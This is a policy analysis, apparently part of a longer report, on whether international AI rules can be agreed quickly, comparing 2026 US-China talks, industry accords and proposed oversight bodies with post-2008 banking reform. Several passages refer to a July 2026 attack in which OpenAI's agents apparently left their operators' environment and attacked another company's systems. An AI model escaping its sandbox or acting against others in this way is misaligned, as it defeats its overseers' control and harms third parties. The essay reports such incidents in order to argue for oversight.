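American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington (China Daily, 21 September 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). On 25 September the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks are to cover the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

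Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports him saying that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent's speech described plans, so it is not evidence that the round took place or that the channel works.

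The channel is a political promise that no outside body checks. Bessent set no threshold for a serious incident and no deadline for reporting one. In the July attack, OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the known victim was not a Chinese company, so the American government could reasonably have reported the incident at once, a week later or not at all. A channel may still be useful, because a government under attack by runaway agents needs a way to find out whether another government sent them. For that, the two sides need working contacts more than a treaty.

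### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's September report on the signing.

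The outside audit is the most substantial part of the accord because the company doesn't assess itself. But a bank's auditor compares its accounts with a detailed standard, and AI has no equivalent that every company accepts, so two auditors could examine similar controls and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. The accord also sets no legal penalty for failing an audit. Trump promised to appoint somebody to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the American securities regulator, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", though the title by itself gives Clayton no power to fine a company.

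American regulators can still use their existing powers. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. But Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident did not prompt it.

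### Whether the rules should bind

In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He said he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. This argument has force because if American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the United States could lose its lead without making the technology any safer. But Trump also signed the accord and agreed to the safety channel, so he does not object to every form of control.

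Supporters of voluntary rules can also point to companies that paused or delayed models without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents in September, then shelved a planned release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can decide to do this in a day, whereas a legislature may need years to write a rule, and the rule may address the wrong problem.

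Those who want binding rules answer that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A law could remove that disadvantage by applying to every company in its jurisdiction. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Five days later the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

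Large developers may favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely but not to reject them. The more serious problem is that national laws do not reach developers abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to address this by proposing outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI promised to match it, but the other two depend on competitors and governments.

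Trump's argument is much stronger against a halt than against binding rules in general. A duty to report a serious incident within days, or to let an independent expert check the barriers around a test, would barely slow development and would give competitors little advantage. Supporters of binding rules have a good case for such measures, but a mandatory slowdown is harder to defend because they would need to show that other countries would slow down too, or that the danger was great enough to justify falling behind.

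### The G20 meeting in Miami

The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. Ceballos (2026) reports in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* that it will be their first summit in the United States since Pittsburgh in 2009, and that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. The State Department described the subjects more broadly, as economic growth and security, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami* (2026).

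The United States has narrowed the G20's work from 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The main themes are energy, deregulation and innovation, which includes AI and other new technologies. The finance track includes a review of the financial rules written after 2008. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that unnamed sources thought Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet. They could discuss the incident channel there, but neither account of the agenda mentions a plan for binding AI rules.

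## What the financial record implies for the speed of AI rules

By 4 December 2026, 141 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and the international responses contained no draft rule for AI developers. The Basel Committee published draft rules for trading books, with formulas and percentages, 123 days after Lehman failed. It already had working rules, national supervisors and decades of practice, while governments have only some of these for AI.

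### What carries over

Most of the texts agreed quickly after 2008 started from a draft or a working rule. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that an AI failure may not change policy unless well-placed people already have a proposal ready.

Some of the material for international AI rules already exists. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presents state laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a national standard and then a global one. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI, which would clearly prefer one rule to fifty different state rules. But the route he describes is realistic, since the IASB also borrowed from one country's rule in 2008. The Californian and New York laws don't set a level of safety that a model must reach, so an international text built quickly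 on them would probably cover reporting but not limit what developers may release.

Existing bodies can also act quickly within their own field. By 20 April 2026 the FSB was collecting information from its members about Anthropic's Mythos model (Claims Journal, *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026), and it finished its guidance for financial firms in October. It has no such role for AI developers, so its chair, Andrew Bailey, could only ask other authorities in a letter on 31 August to support safe model releases (FSB). He also warned in the letter that many jurisdictions had no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying frontier models (Mediafax, *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*).

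A former G20 negotiator argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can also create new bodies quickly. One example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It published forty recommendations the following April, in less time than the Basel Committee took to finish its 2009 package. But its members already had police forces and bank supervisors to carry out the recommendations. A new body can apparently write recommendations quickly if the countries behind it have officials who know the subject, but few countries have such officials for frontier AI.

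The date of an agreement is also a poor guide to when it will bind anyone. The same article cites the 2021 deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax, which unravelled when Donald Trump withdrew the United States on his return to office. As with the FRTB, one large country disrupted the timetable for the rest.

### What does not carry over

| | Finance in 2008 | AI in 2026 | Likely effect on agreement about AI |
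|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | A common capital ratio since 1988 | Few agreed measures of risk | Slower |
| Supervisors | In every major country, with access to banks' data | Few, and mostly new | Slower |
| Losses | Countable in money | Often hard to count or trace | Slower |
| Firms that lag on safety | Investors and other banks could avoid them | They may gain customers | Slower |
| Leading states | Mostly allies | Rivals | Slower |
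| Firms at the centre | Many large banks in many countries | A handful of developers | Faster |

In 2009 the Basel Committee could tell banks to multiply a risk measure by three, and every large bank knew which measure it meant. Negotiators who wanted a similar rule for AI would have to agree which danger to measure, which test to use and who runs it before they could argue about the limit. The Basel Committee's members spent more than a decade comparing their different capital rules before they agreed on a common one.

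The small number of AI developers helps speed agreement on rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models before release. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Large banks, by contrast, spent 2010 forecasting heavy losses from Basel III. This comparison slightly overstates the AI companies' willingness to accept rules, because the tests would be voluntary at first and therefore easy to endorse.

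Market pressure is harder to reproduce for AI. Investors could shun a bank with too little capital because they expected to lose money if it failed. But an AI developer that skips a safety test may reach the market sooner, and much of the harm may fall on other people. As a substitute for market pressure, Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This could persuade countries that buy AI from American companies to comply, but China would have much less reason to because it builds its own.

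Bremmer and Suleyman argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology. Events in November 2026 partly bear this out. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to technology days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). But the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

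AI has only two leading states, the United States and China, which could speed agreement if they ever wanted the same rule. In January 1987 American and British regulators published a joint proposal on bank capital, and the Basel Committee had a draft for all its members by December. But the United States and Britain were allies, whereas the United States now restricts China's access to advanced computer chips.

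### The lag in doublings

AI also changes faster than banking, so the same delay may do more harm. The delay can be measured in doublings of the length of task that AI models can complete. METR, a research group that tests AI models, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calculated 4.2 months at an 80% success rate.

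The calculation is:

growth in task length = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The July 2009 market-risk text took 29.6 months to reach its revised start date, when it also took effect in the EU. At four months per doubling, that is 7.4 doublings, or about 170-fold growth. At seven months, it is 4.2 doublings, or about 19-fold growth.

| From the text of 13 July 2009 to | Months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
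|---|---|---|---|
| Original start date, 31 December 2010 | 17.6 | 21-fold | 6-fold |
| Revised start date, 31 December 2011 | 29.6 | 170-fold | 19-fold |
| Start in the United States, 1 January 2013 | 41.6 | 1,350-fold | 60-fold |

Suppose negotiators agree on a rule when the best model can do one-hour tasks. After 29.6 months, the best model could do tasks of about 170 hours at the faster rate, roughly a month of full-time work. At the slower rate, it could do 19-hour tasks, or between two and three working days of work. The one-year deferral of 2010 alone is long enough for task length to double three times at the faster rate.

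These figures illustrate scale and are not a forecast. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, which are tidier than most real work, and a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. In May 2026 METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could yet verify a figure of 170 hours. The growth may also slow. Over the eight years the EU will have needed for the FRTB, the faster rate would give 24 doublings, or about 17 million-fold growth, which is so large that the rate should not be extended that far.

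Rules also don't become outdated in proportion to the length of the tasks an agent can do. A duty to report an intrusion within 72 hours works much the same whether the agent can work for an hour or a month. But a rule that names particular tests, or relies on a person checking each step, could be out of date before it takes effect. The calculation therefore matters most for rules that depend on what models can do.

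### Whether a visible failure produces good rules

People who write about AI risk call a failure a "warning shot" if it does limited harm but could persuade governments to prevent something much worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the open question of how a warning shot leads to useful change, and suggests historical case studies.

*Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people tend not to act on a known risk until a single event makes it feel real. The 2008 crisis fits this pattern. The Financial Stability Forum had published 67 recommendations five months before Lehman failed, but heads of government took charge only after the failure.

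Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls it a fantasy to count on a small disaster to bring easy support in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025). She thinks campaigners have to win people over beforehand, through petitions, institutions and many tiring conversations. A commenter on the piece preferred the term "windows of opportunity", which need not be disasters, and agreed that people should prepare for them.

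Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone if anyone built it, raise a different objection. *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Governments might then respond to that system and do nothing about the larger danger. Silicon Valley Bank is a small precedent from finance, since its failure did little to advance a pending rule on other risks.

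*Warning shots for AI existential risk* turns such doubts into eight conditions. The event must be likely, come early enough to act on, and be sudden, unexpected and shocking. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. The essay notes that the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused queues and panic buying and drew in the White House, while more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016 made little lasting impression outside the security community. The July 2026 attack does well on suddenness and on blame, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, but badly on shock, because it did not interrupt fuel or electricity supplies.

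The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response. But it argues for a halt to frontier development, and by that standard the whole reform programme after 2008 would count as inadequate, since nobody stopped banks from trading. A failure could still lead to a useful reporting rule, even if the response fell far short of a halt.

Another essay called *Warning shots* argues that people don't need a catastrophe to reach agreement. Its example is that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only on the details. This is a poor example, because it followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because countries haven't agreed on a standard until they agree on its details.

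The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, usually briefly. Thomas Birkland compared American responses to natural disasters and industrial accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that earthquakes influenced policy more than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was already pressing for better protection. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in March 1989, Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock by passing an oil-pollution law in August 1990.

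This research and the financial cases support Elmore's view on preparation, though they also suggest that prepared proposals can wait for years if no failure occurs. They are less useful for judging whether the resulting rules are good, since those agreed quickly and those agreed slowly both needed correction.

### An AI stability board

Ian Bremmer, a political-risk consultant, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in 2023. Like the FSB, it would look for dangers and coordinate national authorities. It would also deal directly with technology companies, and it could remove an extremely dangerous model from the internet or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has never had such power over a bank, so an exact copy of the FSB would be much weaker than the board they proposed.

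The idea returned in 2026. At the G7 summit in June, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, a former FSB chair, compared AI executives' proposed forum with the FSB, according to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The think tank SCSP has proposed FAIRR, a G20 forum that would draw up voluntary rules for national regulators to apply. On 21 September, 22 leaders called for countries to explore a new institution under the United Nations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

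| Proposal | Powers | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board, 2023 | Coordination, removal of dangerous open models | Member |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Standards, with access to AI for those who follow them | Not settled |
| Hassabis's testing body, July 2026 | Voluntary tests, later compulsory for the American market | Chinese models covered, but no way to compel their developers |
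| FAIRR | Voluntary rules | Inside the G20 |
| Institution under the UN, September 2026 | Standards and verification, still to negotiate | Did not sign the call, nor did the United States |

The companies disagree about including China. In May OpenAI supported a global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted cooperation on chips and model access to exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

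An AI version of the FSB would have very little to coordinate, because AI has few counterparts to the committees and supervisors that the FSB brings together. The FSB also came too late to explain the early speed of agreement. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) rightly insists on enforcement, but it mistakenly says that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after 2008. The error matters for the argument because the committee was already 34 years old in 2008 and ready to work.

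An AI counterpart to the Basel Committee is therefore more urgent than a stability board. The officials who test models in their own countries, including those at national AI safety institutes, could meet regularly and write common testing methods. A stability board could later check whether countries apply them.

Hassabis's proposed national body would not need international agreement. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and the government oversees, and he wanted it running by the end of 2026. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own (Stan, *Google, OpenAI,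 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The companies would pay for their own examiner, which gives them influence even if most of the board is independent. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. The hedge funds missed a deadline for a voluntary code in 2009, which is a discouraging precedent for relying on industry.

### Standards drafted in advance

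The financial record best supports drafting rules in advance, which governments can do without a new institution. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggesting that governments were unprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years. The paper recommends that companies share their analyses of how accidents could happen, so that officials can write and rehearse response plans.

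The definition of an incident is a good place to start. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) looks at American industries that must report events even if nobody was harmed. Nuclear operators report many possible precursors of an accident, and biology laboratories report any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill. A similar AI rule could require a report whenever an agent leaves the environment its operator set for it. That rule would have covered the July attack from the moment the agents got out, whereas California's definition may not cover it that early.

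The main risk is that a draft fits the last failure better than the next one. Roberta Romano made a similar complaint about crisis laws, and fast-moving technology makes the problem worse. Drafters could reduce the risk by settling definitions, deadlines and responsibilities now and leaving the technical limits blank. The Basel III negotiators also settled the design before the ratios, but Germany objected to that order in 2010, and governments may object to it for AI too.

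### Thresholds that trigger action

The 22 leaders wanted the new institution to bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. With an automatic trigger, governments would not have to wait for a visible failure. Basel III's conservation buffer is a working example from finance, since it limits a weakened bank's payouts without a new decision.

Such triggers depend on a measure that people trust, and AI doesn't have one. For instance, a threshold set at tasks that take a person a week would be above the range METR considers reliable. Developers could also adapt to the threshold. An incident regime, even according to the proposal for it, would encourage companies to make as few safety claims as possible, because a claim that proves false creates an incident to report.

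Automatic rules may also be relaxed under pressure, as happened when supervisors eased the market-risk formula in 2020. A trigger that stops a model's release would face similar pressure, with more money at stake. A trigger that just requires governments to meet within two weeks is easier to defend, because a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting.

Even that requires a threshold. As of 17 November, public statements about the U.S.-China channel did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that each government would first need its own system for companies to report serious incidents. The two could then agree when to notify each other.

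### Interim rules with review dates

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that nobody can fully specify AI rules at the outset, which makes interim rules attractive. Hassabis's plan also has an interim stage, in which developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would become compulsory once they had proved effective, but he set no date for this. The July 2009 financial rules were also interim, and European banks were still using them 17 years later.

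A review date would help, but six years, the upper end of Romano's range for crisis laws, is far too long for an AI rule, because it would span 18 doublings at four months each. An annual review would make more sense for the technical parts, with a longer period for reporting duties and definitions. The rule should stay in force until something at least as strict replaces it.

Frequent reviews have a serious drawback. Each one gives developers another chance to weaken the rule, often when few voters are watching, as John Coffee would expect. Large companies can afford to send lawyers every year, while critics and small firms may not. Revising the text would also take regulators' staff away from examining models. Limiting the annual review to test methods and numbers would contain the problem, though changing a number can weaken a rule as much as changing its wording.

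### Limits on later deferral

When the GHOS postponed the last part of Basel III in 2020, no rule required it to show that a shorter delay would have been insufficient. An AI agreement could allow only one deferral of fixed length, require published reasons for it, and keep reporting duties in force during the delay. Such limits can work. For example, the American relief on the leverage ratio expired on time.

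However, a limit on delay can turn pressure for more time into pressure for a weaker rule. Once the European Commission had used up its two years of permitted delay for the EU's new market-risk rules, it moved to soften them. Legislatures can also change their own deadlines, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Some delays are also justified. If a strict limit on delays had forced countries to apply the 2016 version of the FRTB on time, banks would have had to use calibrations that the Basel Committee later corrected. An AI test could have similar faults, and a regulator that found them would need a legal way to postpone it. Requiring only the working parts of a rule to start on time would meet much of this objection, if drafters had made the parts separable.
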